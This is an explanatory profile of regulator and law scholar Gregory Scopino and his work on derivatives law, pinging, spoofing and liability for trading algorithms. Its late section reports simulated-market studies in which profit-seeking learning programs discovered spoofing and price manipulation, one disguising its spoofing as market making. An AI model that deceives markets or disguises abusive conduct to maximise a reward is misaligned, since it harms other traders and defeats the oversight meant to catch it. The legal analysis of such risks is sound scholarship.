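# Gregory Scopino: from derivatives regulator to scholar of algorithmic trading law

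## Who is Gregory Scopino, and what has he done as a lawyer?

Gregory Scopino is an American lawyer who has worked for two federal financial regulators. He spent roughly a decade or more at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees trading in derivatives, contracts tied to things like wheat, oil and interest rates. He then moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks, bonds and investment funds. Alongside his government work, he has taught law at Cornell and Georgetown and written about trading software, most fully in his book *Algo Bots and the Law* (2020).

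According to his faculty profile at Georgetown Law, Scopino earned a BA at Pennsylvania State University and a law degree (JD) at Cornell. He then worked as a litigator at the New York firms Cravath, Swaine & Moore and, later, Patterson Belknap Webb & Tyler. At these firms he handled securities and antitrust cases, as well as civil and criminal appeals. The profile doesn't give years for any of this, so the timing of his later government jobs comes mostly from the author notes on his publications.

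### The markets and the people in between

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a commodity price or an interest rate. The CFTC takes its name from one kind, the futures contract, which is a standardised, exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Suppose a farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of wheat and sells futures for that amount at $6 a bushel. If wheat has dropped to $5 by harvest, the farmer earns $5,000 less on the grain than planned but makes about $5,000 on the futures. If the price had risen instead, the extra income from the grain would have offset the loss on the futures. The buyer may be a miller worried about rising prices, or a speculator who never takes delivery of the wheat. Few futures end in delivery. The CFTC's public overview of these markets gives similar examples of airlines and utilities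 that hedge fuel costs, and exporters that guard against swings in exchange rates.

A swap is an agreement to exchange future payments. For a long time, banks negotiated most swaps privately with their customers instead of trading them on an exchange. In *Regulating Fairness*, an article about how banks sold these products, Scopino (2014) describes a typical interest rate swap. Two parties pick a sum, say $100 million, and a period, say 20 years. One pays a fixed rate on that sum at regular intervals, and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. They use this "notional" sum only to calculate the payments and never exchange it. In the mid-2010s, the markets under the CFTC had a notional value of about $31 trillion in futures and options and at least $400 trillion in swaps, though far less money was at risk.

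Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to enforce the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs US derivatives markets. The agency focuses much of its attention on intermediaries, the people and firms that stand between customers and the market. With few exceptions, only members of a futures exchange can place trades there, so a customer normally goes through a broker, which the Act calls a futures commission merchant. Smaller independent firms called introducing brokers find customers and refer them to the larger brokers. Commodity trading advisors sell advice about derivatives, and commodity pool operators run funds that trade derivatives with money from many investors.

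All of these must register with the CFTC. A federal appeals court called registration "the kingpin" of the Act's machinery, a phrase Scopino (2015) repeats in *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*. Registration gives the agency a list of who is in the business, and it is also a way to keep unfit people out. The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, handles applications on the CFTC's behalf and checks each applicant's past. The Act sets out fourteen lesser grounds for disqualification and eight serious ones, including a conviction for a fraud-related felony within the last ten years. A person who fails the check generally cannot work as a futures professional.

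Those who pass become registrants and must follow the CFTC's conduct rules. Salespeople generally have to pass an examination, registrants must take ethics training, and Regulation 166.3 requires firms to supervise their staff. Working as an unregistered intermediary is illegal even if the failure to register was an honest mistake, and the CFTC's authority extends to people who should have registered but did not.

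But Congress built the system mainly around professionals who deal with customers, so a large firm that belongs to an exchange and trades only its own money may not need to use a broker or register, however much it trades.

### Suing for fraud and manipulation

Scopino's first known post at the CFTC was in its Division of Enforcement. According to the author note in *Algo Bots and the Law*, he had more than a decade of experience as a financial regulator in Washington by 2020. Georgetown Law lists no agency other than the CFTC before the SEC, so he had probably joined the CFTC by about 2010. He left Enforcement before 2014, when his articles began to list a different job title.

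The division investigates suspected violations of the Commodity Exchange Act and brings civil cases over them. According to the CFTC's *Enforcement Actions* page, it pursues registrants, people who trade on US futures exchanges, and people who market futures and options improperly. A defendant who loses may have to pay a penalty, give up profits or stop trading, but only criminal prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

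According to Georgetown Law, Scopino worked on civil prosecutions "across the country" over fraud or manipulative trading in derivatives. Fraud can include misleading omissions as well as outright lies. Courts have found it where a firm's salespeople talked up some customers' profits and left out the losses, and where a firm concealed that the great majority of its customers had lost money. Manipulative trading includes wash trades, in which a trader takes both sides of a prearranged deal, creating the appearance of a busy market, and "banging the close," which means buying or selling heavily in the last moments of the trading day to move the closing price.

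One case from those years was the CFTC's action against Optiver, a Dutch trading firm. In 2012 Optiver settled allegations that it had banged the close in the US oil market in 2007 with a rapid-fire tool nicknamed "The Hammer". The firm gave up $1 million in profits and paid a further $13 million, as Scopino recounts in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2016). There is no known evidence that he worked on the case. Georgetown Law doesn't name any of the cases he did work on, and no complaint or court order with his name on it has been found.

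The article also explains that many of the claims the CFTC can bring require proof of the defendant's state of mind, a difficulty that any enforcement lawyer in this field would have met. The agency often has to show what the trader knew or intended, not just that a trade moved the price.

### Interpreting the rules, and helping to write them

By 2014 Scopino was a special counsel in the Division of Swap Dealer and Intermediary Oversight (DSIO), which had been created only a few years earlier because of the 2008 financial crisis.

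In *Regulating Fairness*, Scopino describes conduct that a US Senate investigation had uncovered. Some banks had put mortgage-related assets they expected to do badly into complex derivatives and sold these without telling buyers what they contained. Some sold derivatives at inflated prices, refused to explain how they had set those prices, and marked the products down almost immediately after the sale. In some deals, the bank was betting against the product it was selling. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote much of the Commodity Exchange Act. It gave the CFTC authority over most swaps, left those based on securities to the SEC, and put swap dealers under federal conduct rules. By February 2014, 98 firms had provisionally registered as swap dealers.

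To cope, the agency abolished its Division of Clearing and Intermediary Oversight on October 9, 2011 and split the work between two new divisions, according to the CFTC's *Reassignment of Commission Staff Responsibilities and Delegations of Authority* (2013). The Division of Clearing and Risk took over clearing, the process in which a central body guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay. DSIO became responsible for the intermediaries, which now included swap dealers as well as the brokers, advisers and fund operators of the futures markets.

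According to Georgetown Law, Scopino helped the division give market participants guidance on what CFTC regulations meant and assisted with the new rules that Dodd-Frank required. The work differed from his first post, in enforcement, where a lawyer usually meets a firm after something has gone wrong and has to prove a violation. A lawyer in DSIO often hears from the firm beforehand, because it wants to know whether a rule covers what it plans to do.

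Much of this guidance comes in letters. A firm can ask the staff to interpret a rule, exempt it from one, or say they will not recommend enforcement action if it goes ahead with a plan. The answers can substantially change what the rules cover. In October 2012, for instance, CFTC staff read the definition of "commodity pool operator" more broadly than a leading court decision had, and a broader definition can cover fund managers who thought they did not need to register.

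When the CFTC writes rules, it has to turn general instructions from Congress into something a firm can follow. Dodd-Frank required swap dealers to communicate with their customers "based on principles of fair dealing and good faith", and the CFTC adopted a rule to that effect in 2012. Scopino found it vague. He wrote in *Regulating Fairness* that the agency had offered little beyond general statements about which communications it would forbid, and had not settled what state of mind a violation required. He was by then working in the division that oversaw swap dealers, but he wrote the article in a personal capacity, with the usual notice that its views are his own. His criticism therefore does not show what the CFTC thought of its rule or that he helped draft it.

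It is unknown which rules he did help with. No staff letter or published rule that names him has turned up either, but this means little because the CFTC lists only a few staff members as contacts when it publishes a rule. The 2013 notice on the reorganisation, for example, lists only the chief counsel and one special counsel for DSIO. A lawyer could work on such documents for years without being publicly named.

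In November 2020 the agency renamed DSIO the Market Participants Division. The CFTC's *Revision of Certain Provisions to Incorporate Changes in the Commission's Administrative Structure* presented this as a merger with the office that educated customers, meant to simplify how market participants dealt with the agency. A later rule from the CFTC (2024), however, places customer education under the Office of Public Affairs and explains the new name simply as a more succinct description of the division's work. The division still oversees the same intermediaries, so the two names in Scopino's biographies refer to essentially the same job.

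### The move to the SEC

Scopino later became a senior counsel in the Investment Company Regulation Office of the SEC's Division of Investment Management. Georgetown Law says he works there on the regulation of investment advisers and of collective investment vehicles such as mutual funds, which pool money from many investors for a manager to invest. This work is related to his old field, because commodity pool operators and commodity trading advisors, two of the groups DSIO oversaw, do much the same for derivatives as fund managers and investment advisers do for securities.

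He most likely left the CFTC after the summer of 2021, but the date is uncertain. The CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2021), published that August, still calls him a special counsel at the CFTC. It uses the division's new name, Market Participants Division, while the book uses the old one, so the reviewer probably did not just copy the book's author note.

People still often describe him as a CFTC lawyer because his articles and book all date from his years there. The best evidence of where he works now is his Georgetown profile, which was still online in 2026 and describes his SEC post in the present tense. But the profile is undated, and no other source confirms that he still held the SEC post or his teaching position at Georgetown at the end of that year.

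## How did teaching derivatives law lead him to write about trading algorithms?

Scopino's writing on derivatives grew out of a course he taught alongside his government job. In the preface to *Algo Bots and the Law*, he credits Anne Lukingbeal, a former dean of students at Cornell Law School, with encouraging him to take up teaching and scholarship. He designed a course on US derivatives regulation at her suggestion and taught it at Cornell for four years with Gary Barnett. Barnett was then the director of DSIO, the CFTC division where Scopino worked.

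While researching material for his classes, Scopino realised he had collected enough information and ideas for academic articles, and he wrote six. In 2017 he moved from Cornell, a flight away in upstate New York, to Georgetown, a short drive from his home and office. Chris Brummer of Georgetown's law school helped bring him there. At both universities he taught part-time, as an adjunct, while holding his main job elsewhere. The six articles and the materials for a course he began teaching in 2017 became the basis of the book.

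None of this explains why he chose software as his main subject, and he gives no reason in the preface. Timing was probably a large factor. By early 2010, automated trading systems, which choose and send orders without a human approving each one, accounted for more than half the volume in several major product groups at the exchange operator CME Group. In September 2013 the CFTC asked for public comment on how to control the risks of such systems. Scopino was teaching at Cornell by June 2014, and anyone who taught the Commodity Exchange Act in those years had to explain how rules designed for brokers and floor traders applied to computers.

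### The articles

His first known article, *Regulating Fairness*, which Scopino published in the *Nebraska Law Review* in 2014, was about swap dealers and not about automation.

His next three articles were about automation. One, on high-speed "pinging," appeared in the *Connecticut Law Review* in February 2015. In the *Columbia Business Law Review* that year, Scopino (2015) asked whether software that replaces human brokers and advisers should have to register as they do. In the *Florida Law Review*, he addressed liability when an automated system breaks the trading rules. That article is in a 2015 issue, but the journal posted it in January 2016, so both years appear in citations.

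Scopino (2017) then returned to the conduct of banks in a *Hofstra Law Review* article, *Expanding the Reach of the Commodity Exchange Act's Antitrust Considerations*. He discussed the cartels that had rigged benchmarks such as LIBOR, an interest rate used to set payments on many swaps. The CFTC had managed to treat the rigging as fraud or manipulation, but he doubted that this would always work. Banks can agree to boycott a competitor without deceiving anyone, and a manipulation claim requires proving that the defendant specifically intended to create an artificial price, which he considered almost impossible. The Dodd-Frank Act had given the CFTC a separate power over anticompetitive conduct, but only by swap dealers, which left out most of the market. He wanted Congress or the CFTC to ban such conduct by everyone in the derivatives markets. The article does not discuss algorithms, but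 the difficulty of proving intent is also central to his work on trading software.

The sixth article remains unidentified. Scopino describes the group as "primarily (although not exclusively)" about how algorithmic trading and other new technology strain existing rules, which fits the five identified articles, three of which are on that subject.

### Pinging and front running

The Connecticut article was the first of the three on automation to be published, although a draft of the Florida one was already available in June 2014. Scopino completed an initial version of the Connecticut article on July 21, 2014, a few months after Michael Lewis, in his book *Flash Boys*, accused high-frequency traders of rigging the stock market. High-frequency trading is automated trading that sends and cancels orders faster than a person can react. *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed "Pinging" and "Front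 Running"* (Scopino, 2015) cites an estimate that a computer could make more than 1,000 trades in the blink of an eye.

The usual targets are mutual funds and other large investors. A fund that wants to buy thousands of futures will push the price up if everyone can see the order, so its software breaks the order into small pieces. Pinging, named after the sound pulses used in sonar, is a way to find the order anyway. The fast trader sends small test orders at several prices and immediately cancels any that nobody fills. An order that fills at once shows that someone is waiting to trade at that price. After enough test orders, the trader may also work out how the fund's software behaves, for example that it raises its price whenever it fails to buy. The trader then buys the contracts on offer before the fund can and sells them to the fund at a higher price.

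Suppose a fund wants to buy 2,000 oil futures, each for 1,000 barrels, at about $80 a barrel. A fast trader's small sell orders keep filling instantly at $80, which suggests a large buyer. The trader buys everything on offer up to $80.04 and then offers to sell at $80.05. If the fund pays five cents a barrel more on the whole order, the tactic has cost it $100,000.

Scopino took much of his account of pinging from a December 2013 letter to the CFTC by Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The letter shows how pinging could work, but it comes from a critic and does not measure how often pinging happened.

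Many critics called the tactic front running. Typically, a front-running broker receives a large order from a customer and trades for its own account first, knowing that the customer's order will move the price. Charles Munger, Warren Buffett's business partner, complained in 2013 of "legalized front-running" by high-speed traders. Scopino disputed both that the tactic was legal and that it was front running. In a shorter version for a Columbia Law School blog, he points out that many high-frequency firms have no customers to betray and that pinging does not rely on nonpublic information. Derivatives law had also long been permissive about trading on nonpublic information, so comparing pinging to insider trading would probably not have helped a plaintiff much.

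He compares pinging instead with banging the close, wash trading and spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it can be executed. Courts and regulators treat all three as deceptive because they give other traders a false impression of activity in the market. Ping orders, he argues, are decoys that trick a large trader into revealing its plans. On that basis Scopino tests the tactic against four provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act:

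- Section 4c(a)(2)(B) forbids using a transaction to produce a reported price that is not "true and bona fide". The CFTC had already applied it to bids and offers, in cases against Bunge Global Markets in 2011 and the Gelber Group in 2013.
- Section 4c(a)(5)(C) bans spoofing.
- Section 9(a)(2) bans knowingly delivering false or misleading reports on market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. The CFTC had used it in the same two cases, on the theory that a bid or offer can itself cause a false report.
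- Section 6(c)(1) bans manipulative and deceptive devices. The CFTC put it into effect through Rule 180.1, which covers reckless as well as intentional conduct.

He gives the last of these the most attention. Congress added it in the Dodd-Frank Act and modelled it on the main antifraud provision of US securities law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who wrote it, said courts could look to earlier securities rulings when interpreting it. Under those rulings, spoofing, wash trading and banging the close were already illegal, and judges had refused to let a fraudulent scheme succeed just because it was new.

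Scopino concludes that at least some pinging is "arguably" illegal, especially when the trader cancels most of the orders, and that the funds on the other side could sue over it. He takes no position on whether high-speed trading is good or bad. He limits the argument to firms whose staff deliberately programmed a system to ping, and leaves the harder problem of a machine's "state of mind" to the Florida article.

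The comparison with spoofing has a weak point. A spoofer hopes that nobody will fill the order, but a trader who pings finds the fund because someone does. A trader who cancels only the orders that nobody takes can argue that it never had the intent the spoofing ban requires. A high cancellation rate doesn't prove that intent either. One of Scopino's own sources estimates that high-speed traders cancel 95% to 98% of their orders, and says they do so because they react quickly to changing prices.

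The broader ban on deceptive devices suits his case better because it doesn't depend on an intent to cancel. But a court would still have to decide what was false about an order that anyone in the market could have accepted. He had support from one outside authority, the body that oversees investment dealers in Canada, which told firms in 2013 that it considered sending orders to detect a large trader, in order to trade ahead of it, manipulative and deceptive.

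### The disclaimer and the headline

When a CFTC lawyer writes that a common trading tactic may be illegal, readers can easily take it as a warning from the CFTC. Scopino's publications therefore carry a notice saying that he wrote in his personal capacity and that the views are not those of his division, other CFTC staff, the agency or the United States. He says in the book's preface that he is required to include it.

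The notice did not prevent confusion. On February 14, 2015, the trade news site Finance Magnates covered the pinging article under a headline ending in "CFTC Report". *HFT Strategies May Breach US Regulation Rule* (Siddiqui, 2015) correctly called the work an independent study, but it also described Scopino as a senior CFTC official and left out the disclaimer. The article was one lawyer's argument, published in a law review, about what the statute might cover, but a trading firm that read only the headline could have concluded that its regulator had found pinging unlawful and might soon bring cases.

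### *Algo Bots and the Law*

Cambridge University Press published the book in October 2020. "Algo bot" is short for "algorithmic robot", Scopino's name for an automated trading system. In the introduction, Scopino sets out to show how algo bots took over most futures trading, how regulators have responded and what they should do next. He writes for newcomers, with jokes and everyday examples, including dairy cows fitted with sensors and a run-down hotel that still advertised colour television.

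The book has 19 chapters, and the first half reads much like a course in derivatives law. After an opening chapter on algorithms, AI and robots, Scopino spends more than 120 pages explaining what derivatives are, first in economic terms and then in legal ones. Much of the legal part concerns court cases about the meaning of "futures contract", a term the statute never defines. He then covers financial technology, including virtual currencies, and the brokers, advisers, fund operators and floor traders that the CFTC regulates.

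He turns to how the law should treat software that does these jobs only around page 250. The later chapters cover states of mind, manipulation, fraud, spoofing and the supervision of trading systems. He ends with sudden price collapses, known as flash crashes, and regulation in the European Union and the G20 countries.

Scopino says in the preface that the book "does not have a single, overarching thesis". He proposes registering the makers of trading software, penalising firms that supervise it badly and creating a fund for the damage from flash crashes. These proposals share the idea that automation has left gaps in rules written for people. But a reader has to get through a great deal of existing law to reach the proposals.

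This was one of the main complaints in the review by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The reviewer, Mark Rzepczynski, called the first half a good primer and praised the clear prose and examples. But he thought Scopino had written for lawyers and neglected people who trade for a living. He wanted a shorter book that covered the future of regulation in more depth and drew on economic research into how orders and prices interact. The lack of economic research is a serious gap in a book about trading software, because whether a rule against cancelled orders would help or hurt other traders is partly an economic question.

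The endorsements on the publisher's page for Scopino's book are far warmer. Ramsi Woodcock of the University of Kentucky predicted that it would become "the leading source in its field", and James Kwak, co-author of the banking history *13 Bankers*, expected it to be the definitive analysis of how robots can upset financial markets. Scopino's preface thanks six of the seven academics who endorsed the book, including Woodcock, Kwak and Brummer, but not Ilya Beylin of Seton Hall Law School. The endorsers are specialists whose opinions matter, but publishers print endorsements to sell books, and most of these came from people who had advised or helped the author.

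The publisher also quotes the phrase "clear prose and good examples" from the CFA Institute review, but omits the rest of Rzepczynski's sentence, which says that Scopino clearly had a legal audience in mind. The full review is a better guide to the book because it covers both strengths and faults, though Rzepczynski judged the book as an economist and market practitioner and did not test its legal arguments. The publisher's page lists six citations of the book. Such counts often miss law reviews, so the true figure may well be higher, but six citations are little support for Woodcock's prediction.

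Georgetown Law lists no publications by Scopino after the book. It mentions undated conference talks on AI regulation and financial technology, some of which may be more recent, and says his research focuses on the use of AI in financial markets.

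## Who is liable when a trading program breaks the rules on its own?

Scopino argues in the *Florida Law Review* that in some cases nobody is liable. The Commodity Exchange Act punishes most market abuse only if someone intended it or was reckless. A program that learns to trade on its own can do the same damage without anyone at the firm intending it. Scopino argues that the CFTC can close much of this gap with Regulation 166.3, which requires registrants to supervise their staff.

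He took his title from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which a bounty hunter identifies androids by testing their emotional reactions. The CFTC also has to find out what was in a suspect's mind, and its best evidence has usually been what traders wrote and said. In the Optiver case, it had evidence of traders openly discussing "hammering" the price of oil. Andrei Kirilenko, formerly the CFTC's chief economist, told a Senate committee in 2014 that "algorithms don't brag on the phone that they just 'hammered the market'" and that regulators could no longer count on such evidence.

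Other lawyers had already pointed out that intent is hard to prove when a computer does the trading. Scopino asks what happens when there is no intent to find. Courts treat people and business entities as legal persons, but not software. A company can have a guilty state of mind only through its employees. Some federal appeals courts look for it in the employee who acted, while others add together what several employees knew. Suppose a self-learning program starts banging the close, and its programmers and operators neither intended this nor ignored an obvious risk of it. Every claim that requires intent or recklessness fails, although the same trades would be illegal if a person made them and would distort the price just as much.

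Scopino had real systems in mind. A Citigroup executive had described the bank's trading program, Dagger, as "self-learning", and since 2007 the New York hedge fund Rebellion Research had let an AI program called Star pick its stocks. He does not accuse either of breaking any rule.

### From accident to specific intent

The claims available to the CFTC require different states of mind, which Scopino ranks by how hard they are to prove:

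- Strict liability requires no proof about the defendant's mind at all. Failing to register is an example.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Courts have applied it to one kind of fraud claim against commodity trading advisors and pool operators, who can be liable for misleading a client without knowing that they were doing so.
- Recklessness is conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of the danger. It is the lowest form of what lawyers call scienter, a culpable state of mind, and it is enough under Rule 180.1, the ban on manipulative and deceptive devices.
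- Intent means acting on purpose and knowing what one is doing. Spoofing and wash trading require at least this.
- Specific intent means aiming at a particular result. In a price manipulation case, the defendant must have wanted to create a price that supply and demand would not have produced.

For self-learning programs, the important distinction is between negligence and recklessness. Negligence is a standard of conduct, so a court can find it without deciding what anyone was thinking.

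The Dodd-Frank Act banned one disruptive practice regardless of the trader's state of mind: buying for more than the lowest price on offer, or selling for less than the highest bid. But the ban does not apply on exchanges where computers automatically match orders at the best price, which is where trading programs operate.

### One program, four claims

Suppose a registered fund operator uses a self-learning program to trade wheat futures and rewards it only for profit. The program holds 100 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. By trial and error, it finds that other traders raise their bids when it places orders to buy 2,000 more contracts just below the market price. It sells its 100 contracts for two cents a bushel more than it could have got before, a gain of $10,000, then cancels the buy orders. Nobody wrote this tactic into the program, and nobody at the firm has noticed it.

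To prove price manipulation, the CFTC would have to show that the defendant could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the defendant caused the artificial price, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. The agency could argue the first three, though lawyers have long struggled to define an artificial price. It would lose on the fourth because no one at the firm wanted to move the price.

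The program kept placing large orders and cancelling them, which looks like spoofing, but the ban requires an intent to cancel from the outset. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough. No employee had any intention about these orders.

Rule 180.1 comes closer. It doesn't require an effect on the price, and the case would depend on what the staff knew or could not have missed. If the exchange had already asked about the cancelled orders and the firm had left the program running, the CFTC would have a good argument. If the firm had merely been careless, the claim would fail, because the agency excluded negligence when it adopted the rule. Scopino accepts that a person could be reckless in controlling a program, but he mostly sets such cases aside, so the gap is narrower than his broadest statements suggest.

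Under Regulation 166.3, by contrast, the CFTC could hold a firm liable without proving that anyone had committed spoofing or manipulation. It would have to show that the firm lacked an adequate system for supervising the people who ran the program, or had one but did not carry it out diligently. A firm could well be liable if it had no alert for large orders that its program kept cancelling, but probably not if it had sensible checks that happened to miss the pattern.

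### When a human is behind the program

The trader Michael Coscia also used software to place and cancel orders, but the intent was his own. Justia's summary of *United States v. Coscia* (2017) describes a program that placed small and large orders at the same time on opposite sides of the market to give a false impression of supply and demand. In 2013, Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, agreed to pay $2.8 million in the CFTC's first case under the Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a grand jury indicted him in October 2014 on six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing, and a jury convicted him of all twelve in November 2015. The judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017.

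Prosecutors proved Coscia's intent partly through the testimony of Jeremiah Park, who designed his software. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) quotes Park as saying that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "[l]ike a decoy". The appeals court also relied on the program's design. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court found that the rules for cancelling large orders were consistent with a design meant to pull them whenever someone might fill them. A lawful trader may also cancel an order, but does so because of something that happens after placing it.

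This method works when a program's design reflects what someone asked for. In the wheat example, though, an investigator reading the code would find a learning procedure and a reward for profit, and the programmer could truthfully testify that nobody asked for a decoy.

### Why supervision may be a negligence standard

When the CFTC adopted Regulation 166.3 in 1978, it chose a general duty to supervise "diligently" rather than a list of specific requirements. No decision had explicitly called this a negligence standard, so Scopino infers it from how cases were decided. Liability cannot be strict, because firms sometimes escape it even when their staff have broken the rules. In a 1995 case against Murlas Commodities, the firm's system had failed to prevent a substantial number of violations. But the violations were spread over two years and made up a small part of its business, so the CFTC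 did not infer that supervision had failed. Other firms have been held liable for missing warning signs, without any finding that they meant harm.

That leaves a test of reasonable care. Scopino thinks the CFTC and the courts compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent registrant rather than an ordinary prudent person. Such a registrant would have read the agency's rules, guidance and staff advisories.

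Some of the cases he relies on involve software. The broker Open E Cry used a trading program that miscalculated customers' profits and losses on Russian ruble futures for seven months, and one customer exploited the error with prearranged trades. The firm's monitoring software could have emailed staff about suspicious trading, but the firm had not set it up to send alerts across the system. The night staff, watching the trades by eye, noticed nothing. Open E Cry paid $250,000 in 2012 to settle the case.

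Two other cases concern Forex Capital Markets and FXDirectDealer, which offered foreign currency trading to the public. Prices on such platforms often move between a customer's click and the trade. The two dealers' platforms accepted orders when the move favoured the dealer and rejected them when it favoured the customer. At Forex Capital Markets this happened thousands of times a day for more than two years and cost customers about $8.3 million. In 2011 and 2013, the CFTC settled claims that the firms had failed to supervise the employees who set up and monitored the platforms. It did not accuse the firms of fraud, and Scopino suggests that the required state of mind may have been too hard to prove.

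An older case helps Scopino more, although it didn't involve an algorithm. In 2001 the CFTC found that the broker LFG had accepted orders from two Japanese firms that looked like wash trades. The agency concluded that they were probably not wash trades, but still held LFG responsible for not asking about them. Scopino needs a similar form of liability, for failing to look into suspicious trading even if the trading turns out to be legal.

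In 2013 the CFTC also used the rule against the broker FCStone, which had let a customer build up an options position that cost the firm about $127 million. The agency alleged no other violation. To show what FCStone should have known, it drew on sources including old rulemaking notices and a 2001 report by CFTC staff.

All four software and risk-control cases, and the one against LFG, ended in settlements, so the CFTC did not have to defend its reading of the rule in court in any of them. Scopino concedes that a judge might not let the agency derive a duty from such scattered sources. He also concedes that most decisions under Regulation 166.3 involve a violation of some other rule, which could make a case without one difficult to win. The software cases are also weaker precedents for self-learning programs, which may invent tactics that even a careful supervisor did not expect. Open E Cry's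 program had a bug, and the currency platforms ran on settings that employees were responsible for.

### What the rule leaves out

Even if courts accept Scopino's reading, Regulation 166.3 binds only registrants, which leaves out some firms that trade only their own money. The CFTC could act against those firms only through the brokers that handle their orders. Courts have also held that injured traders and other private parties cannot sue under the regulation, although they can sue over manipulation and fraud. The regulation's open wording leaves firms without a concrete list of what to do. Scopino also admits that some people would find it unsatisfying if a firm that had disrupted a market were charged only with poor supervision.

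He therefore suggests several ways to strengthen the law. The CFTC could require registrants to monitor their programs for trading that would be illegal if a person did it with the necessary intent, or have the National Futures Association write that rule. A bolder option is to make firms that use such programs liable for specific practices, such as banging the close, if they were negligent. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC broad power to make rules against disruptive trading, and there is a precedent in the negligence standard that applies to some fraud by trading advisors. If agency rules proved insufficient, Congress could change the statute. In a short version of the article for Columbia Law School's blog, Scopino adds that Congress could let injured traders sue over bad supervision.

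In the supervision chapter of *Algo Bots and the Law*, Scopino again gives the limits of such claims a section of their own.

### Yadav's objection

Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, is more pessimistic about what liability can do in automated markets. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) considers intent and recklessness, negligence, and strict liability. It concludes that each standard leaves markets exposed to mistakes, manipulation and disruption, and that automated markets need structural solutions.

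Scopino's article supports her on intent, but his main remedy depends on negligence. To apply negligence, a court needs some idea of what a careful firm does, which is hard to establish when programs keep changing their tactics in response to one another. The half-life of a high-frequency algorithm is often only weeks, according to one of Scopino's sources. Strict liability would avoid this problem, but it would make firms pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

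Scopino could reply that a court can apply Regulation 166.3 without defining a careful algorithm. It can judge the people around the program by checking whether anyone was watching it, whether the alerts worked, and whether staff followed the firm's own procedures. The CFTC has judged brokers this way since at least the 1980s, long before most of them used trading software.

This is a good answer on whether a negligence standard can work, but not on who bears the losses. A well-supervised program can still do serious damage, and the firm would owe nothing for it. If supervision was poor, the CFTC might obtain a penalty or repayment for customers, but other traders in the market could not sue under the rule. Yadav's case for solutions beyond liability is strongest on this point, and Scopino's later proposal for a fund to cover flash-crash damage suggests he saw the problem too.

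### Programs that learn to manipulate

In his article, Scopino asked what would happen if a program taught itself an abusive tactic. Researchers have since seen this happen in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on how to govern AI in finance, describes several such experiments. In one, a program that learned from rewards and had profit as its only goal could discover spoofing and use it as a strategy, as long as it could place and cancel orders. Another research group found that a model could learn to disguise its spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell.

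In a more recent experiment, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a tactic that uses real trades instead of cancelled orders. Their program traded one asset over 21 steps and had to start and finish without owning any of it. In their simulated market, an order ten times as large moved the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader could therefore buy ten units one at a time, raising the price with each purchase, and then sell all ten at once, lowering it by little more than a single purchase had raised it. Large orders also carried higher trading costs, but if the amounts traded were small enough, the trader could expect to profit just from moving the price.

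Nobody gave the program the formula that linked orders to prices. When prices were moderately volatile, it still found profitable manipulation, even with little training data, and it did better than a conventional method that started with the right formula but had to estimate its parameters. Neither method found a way to profit when prices were very volatile, and the conventional method did better when they were calm.

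Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market in which manipulation was the only way to expect a profit, because the price had no trend and the program could not keep what it bought. Their result shows that a program can discover manipulation without instructions, but not how often it would do so if honest strategies were also profitable. The spoofing experiment is more informative on that question because its program had an ordinary profit goal, though that program also traded in a simulation.

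These findings make it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. A prudent registrant in 2026 should know that a program with no goal except profit may learn to spoof. Running one without checking its cancelled orders looks negligent, and continuing after a warning could well be reckless. The CFTC would therefore have a stronger case under Regulation 166.3 and perhaps under Rule 180.1. It would still struggle to prove spoofing or price manipulation, since a firm can know that its program might do either without intending it to.

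CFTC staff issued an advisory on AI in December 2024, but it did not deal directly with this problem. Staff reminded exchanges, clearing houses and registrants that existing rules still apply when they use AI, including AI from an outside supplier (CFTC, 2024). They said they expected firms to assess the risks and update their controls. Their examples for registrants include calculating margin, preparing disclosures and keeping track of customer funds. They discuss abusive trading only as something that exchanges might use AI to detect. The advisory does not mention Regulation 166.3 or programs that learn to manipulate, and staff state that it creates no new binding rules.

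The advisory therefore does not close the gap Scopino described, but it could help the CFTC in a supervision case. Scopino argues that a prudent registrant reads staff advisories. If he is right, a firm that ignored this one and never assessed the risks of its trading program would find it harder to claim that it had supervised diligently.

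## Why did he want trading software registered and its harms insured?

Scopino's main answer to misbehaving trading programs was Regulation 166.3, which binds only registrants and doesn't compensate traders who lose money. He wanted more of the people and firms behind trading software to register so that the CFTC could screen and supervise them. In *Algo Bots and the Law*, he also discussed insurance, which could pay for damage even when nobody was at fault. Few of these ideas began with him, as the CFTC had already asked whether to extend registration and other lawyers had designed the insurance schemes.

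### The program with a bad record

In the *Columbia Business Law Review*, Scopino uses the term "digital intermediary" for software that does the work of a human broker or adviser. The Commodity Exchange Act defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation, so the CFTC cannot sue an algorithm, and a program that picks trades for clients is not subject to the registration, screening and training that apply to people in the same job.

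On Columbia Law School's blog, Scopino gives the example of a trading program that is prone to misconduct. The industry screens only people and firms, so it could ban a human trader with a history of disruptive trading but would miss the program, however bad its record.

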